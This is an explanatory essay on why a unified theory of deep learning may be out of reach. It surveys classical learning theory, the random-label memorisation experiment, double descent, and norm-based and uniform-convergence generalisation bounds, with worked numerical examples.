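# Why a unified theory of deep learning may be out of reach

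## What would count as a unified theory of deep learning?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are large adjustable mathematical functions, to carry out tasks by learning from examples. It underlies today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. Mathematicians have studied neural networks since the mid-twentieth century and have proved much about simplified ones. A unified theory would be one set of principles from which one could derive how networks in general train, what internal features they form and how well they perform. Nobody has such a theory. Researchers disagree about whether it is still to come or out of reach, partly because they use the word "theory" differently.

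### Training a small classifier

LeNet-5, an early network for reading documents, had about 61,000 parameters, according to *Neural networks* (2023). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a network of this size has to recognise handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and passes these values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The network then outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit.

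The parameters start at random values, so at first every digit gets a probability of roughly one in ten. A formula called the loss scores the network's answers with a single number. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct digit. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The average over all the training images is the loss L(θ), where θ is the list of all 61,000 parameters.

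Training lowers this number. An algorithm called backpropagation computes, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Gradient descent then shifts every parameter a short way downhill:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Most programs estimate the slopes from a small random batch of images, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and repeat the step many thousands of times.

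The learning rate matters a great deal, even in a network with one parameter θ and the loss θ². The slope is 2θ, so a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies θ by 0.8 at each step, and θ moves smoothly towards the minimum at zero. A learning rate of 1.1 multiplies θ by −1.2, so it swings from side to side, further out each time. School algebra gives the safe range for this network. In a real network, the steepness differs across directions and changes as the parameters move, and people usually find a good learning rate by trying several.

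Users care about how a network performs on images it has not seen, so engineers keep some images out of training and use them to test it. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rates on the two sets. If a trained network gets 0.5% of the training images and 1% of the test images wrong, its gap is half a percentage point. A network that does perfectly on the training images but badly on the test images has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted accidents of the training examples and missed the pattern behind them.

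Networks ought to be very prone to this, because many of them are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. The digit classifier has about as many parameters as examples. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 had 60 million parameters for 1.2 million training images. Many different functions can therefore fit the training data perfectly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give a simple way of counting them. Functions that fit the training set perfectly can differ only in how they label the test set. For ten digits and 10,000 test images, there are 10 to the power 10,000 possible labellings, only one of which is entirely correct. A flexible enough network could represent nearly all of them, yet training tends to find one of the very few that are almost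 right.

This tendency is called inductive bias, a learner's preference for some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Mingard and colleagues studied it by training networks to learn a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of seven binary digits. They used 64 of the 128 possible strings for training and 64 for testing, so about 2 × 10^19 rules fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picked among these rules at random did no better than chance on the other half. Ten-layer networks trained on the same 64 strings did much better when the true rule was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. When the researchers drew the starting parameters from a much wider range of values, the networks still fitted the training strings but did significantly worse on the simple rules. Fitting the data therefore cannot explain why a network generalises. Something in the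 network and its training favours certain fits. According to the survey *Deep learning* (2021), training algorithms for networks in general also appear to prefer some of the functions that fit the data exactly, and this preference works better than classical statistics would suggest.

### The equations are known and the outcome is not

Physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observation, but researchers already know the rules that govern a neural network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients as an architecture (the arrangement of layers), a dataset, an objective, and a learning rule with its starting values. All of these are explicit, and a researcher can record every parameter and gradient at every training step. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a mathematical model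 in the physical sciences is separate from the material object and may disagree with it, whereas a network is software, so its mathematical description is complete.

Anyone can therefore find out what a network will do by training it, but that is an experiment, and its result is specific to that architecture, dataset and random start. A derivation would give the result, or some feature of it such as the final test error, without the training run. It would also show how the result changes when one of those ingredients changes. Such a derivation is easy for the one-parameter loss above, but nobody can do it for the digit classifier.

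Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. A network has thousands or billions of parameters, and the best value for each depends on the others. The path that training takes through these values depends in subtle ways on hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. The data are complex too. Someone can look at every handwritten digit in MNIST and still have no formula for what makes a seven a seven. People need deep learning largely because they can't write such formulas down.

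A unified theory could describe averages and totals without forecasting all 61,000 final values, just as engineers use thermodynamics to predict how a gas will behave without tracking its molecules. How much detail a theory can omit and still count as unified is disputed.

### Four things called "theory"

For a long time, a theory of learning meant a guarantee. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, recalls that around 2016 the field aimed to derive generalisation bounds for networks trained with SGD. A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the generalisation gap that holds with high probability. It might establish that in 99 cases out of 100, the digit classifier's test error will exceed its training error by at most two percentage points. Such guarantees are valuable where failure would do serious harm. But a bound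 can be correct and still useless, like a limit of 300% on an error rate that can never exceed 100%. Even a tight bound might not explain why the network does well.

An explanation accounts for something that people have already observed. Nguyen credits the bounds of classical learning theory, though loose, with helping to explain why networks often generalise better with more training data. But explanations are easy to produce when the answer is known. Several incompatible theories may allow retrodiction of the same result, which means deriving it from the theory after it is already known. Nguyen observes that many explanations in deep learning arose after the fact, and that the evidence often doesn't favour one over the others.

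Prediction is a harder test, because the theory's claims must be fixed before the experiment. Gal (2015), in *The Science of Deep Learning*, gives the example of dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of a network during training. Dropout came from trial and error. Gal and a collaborator later explained it in terms of Bayesian probability. Their account also implied, though nobody had designed it to, that a certain procedure applied to a network with dropout should measure how uncertain the network's answers are, and experiments then tested this. Gal complained that the field seldom went on to look for predictions that would fail. Nguyen's standard for success is gravity, which holds on the surface of the Earth and also keeps the Moon in orbit, whereas most of the regularities found in deep learning apply only to settings close to those that produced them.

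Researchers can predict a result without being able to explain it. They can forecast the loss of larger models without knowing why scaling laws hold, using only these fitted formulas that link a model's loss to its size, data and computing power. Similarly, astronomers with good tables could forecast eclipses long before Newton's theory of gravity.

Finally, many engineers want a recipe for choosing the architecture, the learning rate or the training data. Gal compared the usual way of finding such recipes to rubbing sticks together and learning which wood burns best without knowing why fire is hot. The Bayesian account of dropout did suggest a recipe for recurrent networks, which process sequences one element at a time. It suggested switching off the same parts of the network at every time step. Such cases are not typical. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), which proposes its own framework,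 describes existing theory as lagging behind practice and offering little guidance on model design or tuning.

Mingard and colleagues warn against conflating the last of these with explanation. Why an overparameterised network generalises at all is a different question from how to make a network that already generalises do somewhat better. Practitioners mostly care about the second question. A good answer to either question might not help with the other.

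A unified theory as defined above has to explain and predict. It would probably lead to recipes too, but it might not provide guarantees, since a theory can be very accurate about how networks behave on average without ruling out rare disasters.

### Three claims about the missing theory

Researchers agree that no unified theory of deep learning exists. Simon and colleagues, who expect a scientific theory to arrive, write that "we have no unified scientific framework" for why or how networks learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) describes the current state of the subject as "plural rather than unified by a single theorem". There are theories of particular limits, architectures and phenomena, each with its own assumptions.

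The forecast that a unified theory is unlikely soon rests mostly on historical evidence, since capable people have tried for decades without producing one. *Quick paper review*, a sceptical response to Simon and colleagues on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports pessimism nearly everywhere, both among people who build AI systems and among academics who used to work on theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent and has given researchers far more to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to form. They expect theorists to settle a list of ten open problems within the next ten years. Past failure is some evidence that a theory won't arrive soon, but it is weaker evidence when the tools and the number of researchers have changed as much as they have here.

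The claim that no unified theory is possible is much stronger, and past failures to find one cannot establish it. It needs an argument about networks, data or mathematics itself. Nguyen raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that networks carry out highly complex computations spread over many components, and that these have no short description a human could follow. Even if that is true of each trained network, it does not rule out a theory. The gas laws are short even though the exact motion of the molecules in a room has no short description. To show that a unified theory is impossible, one would have to show that networks also lack simple regularities at a coarser level, or that any regularities they have cannot be combined into a single theory.

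Whether a unified theory is out of reach depends largely on what "unified" means. Simon and colleagues propose "learning mechanics", a physics-like theory of average training behaviour. *Quick paper review* objects that this does not even try to cover all of deep learning. Both could be right, since a narrower theory might succeed completely even if a unified one has not been found or is impossible.

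### Breiman's questions

Leo Breiman, an influential statistician, set out a convenient test of progress in 1995. Breiman had been refereeing papers for NIPS, the main neural-network conference (now NeurIPS), and published some "Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS". Among them were four questions on which the field had only conflicting stories. In paraphrase:

1. Why do networks with a great many parameters not overfit?
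2. How many parameters does a network effectively have?
3. Why does backpropagation not end up in a poor local minimum?
4. When should one stop training and keep the parameters one has?

The question about overfitting is the puzzle of the 10 to the power 10,000 labellings, which a theory should explain. A theory should also supply the effective number of parameters. If many of the digit classifier's 61,000 parameters are redundant, or if training leaves most of them little real freedom, then the raw count is the wrong measure of its complexity. Any useful guarantee would need a measure like the effective number instead.

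A local minimum is a point where the loss is lower than at all nearby points. Gradient descent can get stuck at one even when the loss is much lower elsewhere, yet in practice large networks routinely reach zero training error. Engineers have a workable method for deciding when to stop training. They set some images aside, track the error on them and stop when it begins to rise. This finds the stopping point by experiment, whereas a theory would derive it from the network, the data and the training algorithm.

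Mingard and colleagues, who reprint the questions, found them "surprisingly relevant" 28 years later. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) also lists why large networks don't overfit among the open problems that call for new theory. A unified theory would need good answers to all four of Breiman's questions. It would also have to explain two things he did not ask about: what internal features a network forms during training, and how its performance changes as it grows.

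## Why did classical learning theory expect large networks to fail?

Statisticians and computer scientists had a mathematical theory of learning from examples long before deep learning succeeded. Its main results put an upper limit on the generalisation gap that depends on the number of training examples and the complexity of the class of functions the learner chooses from. For a large neural network, this limit is so high that it guarantees nothing, and the textbook picture of overfitting suggested that such a network would do badly on new data. Large networks do well anyway, and a 2016 experiment showed that the usual complexity measures could not explain why.

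### Guarantees for a whole class of functions

If a classifier is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its error rate on n labelled images estimates its error rate on all images of the same kind, and the estimate improves as n grows. Training undermines this reasoning because the algorithm chooses the classifier after seeing the images. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads. Similarly, a large set of possible classifiers contains some that fit the training images by luck, and an algorithm that searches for low training error will tend to find them.

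Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, dealt with this by bounding the largest gap between training and test error across the whole class of functions. If the two errors are close for every function at once, a property now called uniform convergence, it doesn't matter which function the algorithm picks. They had drafted the result by July 1966, when neural networks were tiny.

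A class usually contains infinitely many functions, but on a finite set of images they can produce only finitely many different labellings. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on m points. The proof replaces the unknown true error rate with the error rate on a second, imaginary sample of n images, so that only 2n images matter. It then multiplies the number of labellings of these images by the small probability that any one of them has very different error rates on the two halves. For yes-or-no labels, and n of at least 2/ε², this gives:

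P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 4 Π(2n) e^(−ε²n/8)

The exponential factor shrinks quickly as n grows, so the usefulness of the bound depends on how fast Π grows. Rules of the form "answer yes if x is at most a", where x is a single number, can label a row of m points in only m + 1 ways. With 50,000 examples, the formula then puts the gap below about five percentage points with 95% confidence. If a class can produce all 2^(2n) labellings, its growth function increases faster than the exponential factor shrinks. The formula's upper bound on the probability is then above 1 for every possible gap, so it guarantees nothing.

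Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the growth function either equals 2^m for every m or grows no faster than a fixed power of m. The VC dimension, named after them, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, or "shatter". The threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can label the smaller of two numbers "no" and the larger "yes". Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3. For a class with VC dimension d, the limit on the gap is of the order of √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

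The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a closely related framework in 1984, in "A Theory of the Learnable". A class of rules is learnable in this framework if some algorithm can, with high probability, find an approximately correct rule from a reasonable number of examples and in reasonable computing time, whatever distribution the examples come from. Researchers later named this "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning. The VC dimension also determines roughly how many examples PAC learning needs, a result that *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) restates. The VC dimension is therefore close to the right measure if the data may come from the worst possible distribution.

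Real data may be easier than that. The VC dimension depends on whichever points the class can shatter most easily, and the images in an actual training set might be much harder to shatter. Rademacher complexity takes account of this by using the actual inputs x₁ to xₙ. One tosses a coin for each image to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, then looks for the function h in the class whose outputs best match the tosses:

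R = average over tosses of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A class with only one function scores 0 on average, since it matches half the tosses, while a class that can match every sequence of tosses scores 1. For yes-or-no classification, the gap is at most about R plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, so a class with R near 1 has no useful guarantee.

### A network with 1.6 million parameters

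Bartlett and colleagues worked out how VC dimension grows for networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With W parameters in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension is of the order of W × L × log W. Adding parameters or layers therefore weakens the guarantee.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Consider a network with 1,649,402 parameters that has to answer a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Setting the VC dimension equal to the number of parameters is generous to the theory, since it leaves out the factor L × log W. The limit on the gap is then roughly:

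√(1,649,402 / 50,000) ≈ 5.7

That is 570 percentage points, on an error rate that cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the same expression to ten points would take about 165 million photographs. Yet a network of exactly this size, trained on the 50,000 photographs to tell all ten classes apart, labelled every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly, a gap of about 14 points.

A vacuous bound leaves a network's success unexplained, but it doesn't predict failure, since a gap of 14 points is well below 570. In the mid-2010s, there were two obvious ways the theory might still have explained that success. Real photographs might be hard for networks to shatter, or SGD might reach only a small, simple subset of the functions a network can represent. In either case, a better measure of complexity could have given a useful bound.

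### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested both possibilities with one experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10, then trained them again on a copy in which every label was a random class. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "airplane". The architecture, photographs and SGD settings stayed the same. The random labels had no relation to the photographs, so no network could do better than about 10% on the test images.

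The table gives the percentage accuracies that Zhang and colleagues reported for networks trained without special measures against overfitting. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. In the fully connected networks, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
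|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also memorised labels for images of pure noise, reaching zero training error, even though convolutional networks suit natural images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. The loss started falling sooner on noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs from the same category.

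Zhang and colleagues also tried randomising only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, wrong labels included, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the proportion of random labels grew. The networks had evidently learned whatever pattern remained while memorising the exceptions.

The result also held on the much larger ImageNet collection, which has 1,000 classes. With random labels, a larger Inception network got 95.20% of the training images right but only 0.11% of the test images, about what guessing would achieve. Nobody had adjusted its settings to suit the random labels.

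Engineers usually train networks with regularisation, the general name for measures against overfitting, so Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as random crops). These measures helped, but the networks did not depend on them. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test images with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84% with all three measures to 59.80% with none, but random guessing would score only 0.1%. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, although the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. The choice of architecture made more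 difference than regularisation. A fully connected network with weight decay scored only about 53% on CIFAR-10, far below an unregularised Inception network with a similar number of parameters.

### What the experiment rules out

Let C be any measure of complexity that may depend on the class of functions, the images and the algorithm's settings, but not on the labels. Suppose a theorem limits the gap between training and test error to B(C), with high probability, for every possible source of data, including photographs with random labels. On those photographs, the small Inception network had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, so B(C) must be at least about 0.9. C is the same when the labels are true, so the limit is the same too, and the theorem can't rule out a test error of 90%, which is what guessing achieves. A better proof can't lower this limit, because any correct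 theorem of this form has to cover both cases.

VC dimension depends only on the function class, so the argument applies to it directly. Rademacher complexity also depends on the images, but the experiment comes close to measuring it. Networks that can match random labels on the actual photographs have an R near 1, so real photographs are not hard to shatter. The explanation also fails if we count only the functions SGD can reach, because SGD found the memorising functions without any change of settings. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call the size of this smaller set the network's "effective capacity".

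Some theorists had tried to avoid function classes by studying the stability of the algorithm. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss on any example. If the change is always small, the algorithm can't overfit much. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer had used this idea to bound the gap between training and test error for networks that SGD trains for only a few passes over the data. But uniform stability takes the worst case over all datasets, so it too ignores the labels. The random-label experiment, which Hardt and Recht helped run, showed this limitation.

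The argument does not rule out measures that depend on the labels or on the trained function, because these can differ between the two runs. Nor does it rule out theories that make assumptions about the data. Zhang and colleagues briefly considered the size of the fitted coefficients, but in a simpler model, a change that halved the test error made the coefficients larger. They concluded that nobody had yet found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

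### Was rethinking necessary?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that suitable measures had existed for decades. Wilson's position is that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The simplest of the older results starts by dividing a total weight of 1 among all the functions that a learner might produce, before anyone has seen the data. If function h gets weight P(h), then with probability at least 1 − δ every function satisfies:

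test error ≤ training error + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

This bound is nonuniform, meaning that the permitted gap differs between functions and is smaller for those with more weight. A sensible choice is to halve the weight for each extra bit needed to describe the function. A trained network that can be compressed into a small file then has a small permitted gap, however many parameters it had before compression.

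A rough calculation shows how this escapes the random-label argument. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a network that fits into 1,000 bytes has a permitted gap of about 24 percentage points. A network that has memorised random labels for those images, drawn from ten classes, would reproduce every label when run on them, so it can't be expected to compress below the size of the labels, about 166,000 bits. Its permitted gap is about 107 points. The same theorem can therefore give a useful bound for a network that has learned a pattern, even though its bound for one that has memorised noise is vacuous. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, extend the idea from single functions to weighted collections of functions. Wilson complains that the 2021 version of the random-label paper has only one sentence about them.

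Wilson also argues that neural networks are not special in this respect. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise exactly, but given a penalty that rises with the degree of each term, it will fit a straight line to points that lie on one. Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between images, fitted all the MNIST training labels exactly without regularisation and got only 1.2% of the test digits wrong.

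Wilson's logic is right, since the experiment rules out a type of complexity measure and not learning theory as a whole. But the reply leaves much of the original question open, because the bound can be computed only after the network has been trained and compressed, and the theorem doesn't explain why SGD finds compressible functions when the labels are real. Wilson reports evidence that larger networks are more strongly biased toward compressible functions, and calls the reason for this "a fascinating open question".

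### The U-shaped error curve

Classical statistics gave a second reason to distrust large networks. If the same kind of model is trained on many different samples of data, bias is how far the average prediction lies from the truth, and variance is how much the predictions scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance plus noise that no model can remove. A model that is too simple has high bias, and making it more flexible was supposed to lower the bias but raise the variance. Test error was therefore expected to fall and then rise as models grew, in a U shape.

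*A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning* (Suh and Cheng, 2024) gives a version of this trade-off for neural networks. The expected squared error, beyond the noise, is at most the complexity of the class divided by n, plus the square of the best function's error. Enlarging the class lowers the second term and raises the first. A standard textbook concluded that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

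In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) plotted what happens to test error when models keep growing after they fit the training data exactly. In one experiment they trained a model on 10,000 handwritten digits. The model computes N random features of each image and learns only how to combine them. Test error followed the U-shaped curve at first and rose to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit the data and was useless as a classifier. With more features the error fell again, below the bottom of the original U. They named this pattern double descent. The point where a model first fits the training data exactly is called the interpolation threshold. They saw a similar curve in a small neural network trained on 4,000 digits. Its threshold was at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units,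 because each digit requires ten output values.

A case with just one training example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the example's label y is pure noise, so the right prediction for any new example is zero. A linear model with a single feature x fits the label exactly by setting its weight to y/x. If x is 0.05, the weight is 20y, and predictions for new examples will be far off. With 100 features, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the example. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the fit over all the features. If the features are independent random numbers of typical size 1, the error on a new example is then only about y/10. The model has still memorised the noise, but this does little harm to its predictions, which *Deep learning* calls benign overfitting.

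Belkin and colleagues proposed the same mechanism as a general explanation. At the threshold, the model has just enough freedom to fit the data, including its noise. Beyond it, many exact fits exist, and a larger class contains smoother ones. When they fitted curves to ten points, the norm fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000. However, spreading the fit across more features can dilute real patterns as well as noise, and *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. The outcome depends on the noise, the features, the optimiser and the regularisation.

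Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in modern deep networks in 2019. Their account, as summarised in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026), relies on "effective model complexity", roughly the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises effective model complexity, so test error can fall, rise and fall again within one run. Extra data can increase test error by bringing a model that fitted its training set comfortably back to this peak. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses this effect in a model simple enough to solve.

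### How well is double descent understood?

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces double descent to work by physicists and statisticians from 1989 onwards, before the phenomenon had that name. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians had overlooked it because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularisation that hid the peak.

Double descent may not even contradict the U-shaped curve. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined the examples that did not involve neural networks. In one of them, Belkin and colleagues had enlarged a decision tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Neither enlarging a tree nor adding trees produces double descent alone. The peak appeared where the experiment switched from one to the other, and Curth and colleagues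 could move it by switching earlier. In linear regression the switch is less obvious. Once there are more features than examples, the smallest-norm solution still fits only as many effective parameters as there are examples. Further features give it better inputs to combine but do not raise that number. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against an effective number of parameters, the double descent curves became roughly U-shaped. This partly answers Breiman's question about how many parameters a model really has, but only for these simpler methods.

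Raw parameter counts are unreliable for deep networks too. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network would need about a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, but the Inception network that fitted 95% of the random ImageNet labels has only around 24 million. Matching every output value exactly is harder than ranking the right class first, so the threshold depends on what counts as fitting the data.

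The peak is also rare in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that ordinary regularisation tends to remove it, and that it generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size. Another possible reason, which Wilson mentions, is that many language models are not overparameterised. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that double descent is more useful for testing broad theories than as a puzzle to solve for its own sake.

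Experts disagree widely about how much is understood. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) put the figure at about 95%, but treat the question of when overfitting is harmless as a separate and largely unsolved problem. Cheng and Spiegel (November 2026) consider double descent "still not well understood in full generality". Much of the disagreement is about which models to include. Theorists can calculate the whole double descent curve for linear regression, while for deep networks they have plausible mechanisms and many experiments.

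Cheng and Spiegel's experiments suggest that much of the peak comes from relying on a single trained network. They trained small convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. The best strategy is then to give each class a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.303. Near the threshold, networks trained with SGD had an average test loss of 8.659 because they were confidently wrong. The researchers then added noise to the training so that separate runs would sample different parameter settings. When they averaged the predictions of eight of these runs, the loss dropped to 2.303 and the peak disappeared. Their theory splits an upper limit on the test loss into four parts and identifies the one that probably causes the peak, but it doesn't give a formula for the peak's height in a given deep network.

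## Can bounds computed from the trained network explain generalisation?

After the random-label experiment, theorists turned to measures computed from the trained network, such as how large its parameters are or how small a file it can be compressed into. Unlike VC dimension, these can differ between a network that has learned a pattern and one that has memorised noise. Many of the resulting bounds are still vacuous, and some get worse as the training set grows. Bounds based on compression are non-vacuous for large language models, but they don't explain why the trained network is compressible.

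### Margins and stretching

A classifier computes a raw score for each class before turning the scores into probabilities. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A large margin suggests that small changes to the input won't change the answer. But margins mean little on their own, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 makes every margin 100 times larger without changing any answers.

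The remedy is to compare the margin with how much the network can amplify a difference between two inputs. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can amplify such a difference. Rectified linear units never amplify it, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the whole network's amplification.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, based a generalisation bound on this comparison. Behnam Neyshabur, Srinadh Bhojanapalli and Nathan Srebro reached a similar one by another route in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017). Apart from constants and logarithms, both have this form:

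test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + B × S × T / (γ√n)

- n is the number of training examples.
- γ is a margin that the user of the bound picks.
- B is the length of the longest input, treated as a list of numbers.
- S is the product of the spectral norms.
- T is the distance of the weights from reference values fixed before training, such as their random starting values, relative to each layer's spectral norm.

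The two bounds differ only in T. The version by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro includes an extra factor of the depth times the square root of the width. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky avoid this factor by measuring distance differently.

S and T come from the trained weights, so the labels can affect them. When Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, the raw margins looked much the same, but the margins divided by the network's complexity were smaller for random labels. These rescaled margins were also larger for handwritten digits than for CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify in practice.

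However, the formula gives no useful guarantee for deep networks, because S multiplies the layers' worst cases together. If every layer can stretch some input threefold, five layers give a factor of 243 and ten give 59,049, even if no real image comes close to the worst case for all of them. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had already found earlier norm-based bounds vacuous on real networks in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). Supporters could still hope that such formulas would rise and fall with the true gap, despite being far too large.

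### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how test error and two bounds computed from the trained network change with the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST, and stopped each run when the network correctly classified 99% of the training digits with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, while both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, training on ten times as many digits makes the test error about 2.7 times smaller and the bounds at least about 4.8 times larger.

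The bounds grow with the training set size n, despite the √n in their denominator, because the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The distance from the starting weights also grew, at least as fast as n^0.4. Measuring distance from a better reference point would probably not have helped, because when Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate samples, the distance between the results also increased with n. Older bounds based on parameter counts, by contrast, fall as the training set grows.

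The failure depends partly on the training settings, since these networks learned from one image at a time and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. But a theory that explains generalisation should still hold when the batch size changes. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), concludes that such bounds can fail to reflect the basic fact that generalisation improves with more data.

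### Flipping the noise

The norm bounds, like the older ones based on VC dimension, rely on uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter argued that the trouble may lie there rather than in a poor choice of norm. They constructed a problem in which a linear classifier generalises almost perfectly, yet uniform convergence can guarantee almost nothing. It works as follows:

1. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and consists of a signal and some noise. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is a list of D random numbers with mean zero and variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. D is much larger than n, say 1,000 times.
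2. The classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its weights for the signal become 2nu. Its weights for the noise become the sum of all the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label. It has therefore memorised the training noise.
3. On a new example, the signal adds 2nu · 2u = 4 to the score of the correct answer. The new noise has nothing to do with the memorised noise, so it adds or subtracts only about 1. The classifier is almost always right.
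4. On a training example, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32. The total is about 36, so the training error is zero.
5. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, leaving the signals and labels alone. The noise subtracts 32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

The flipped training set is exactly as probable as the original, because positive and negative noise are equally likely.

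A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small share of training sets, up to a quarter of them in this theorem. For at least half of all training sets, it must still hold for both the set and its flipped twin. The classifier trained on one of these sets has a test error near zero and an error of 100% on the twin. The bound has to cover this difference, so it must be close to 100%. Shrinking the class of functions doesn't help, because the argument still works if the class contains only classifiers that the training procedure produces, all with tiny test errors.

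Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained with SGD. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network got all the moved points wrong. Since the points are spread evenly over both spheres, the altered training set is again as probable as the original.

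Two-dimensional slices through the space show how this happens. Near a training point, the network's decision boundary bulges so far that the nearest point on the other sphere falls on the wrong side, whereas near a random new point the boundary usually runs between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but irregular close to the training examples. These irregularities hardly affect test error, but they cause uniform convergence to fail.

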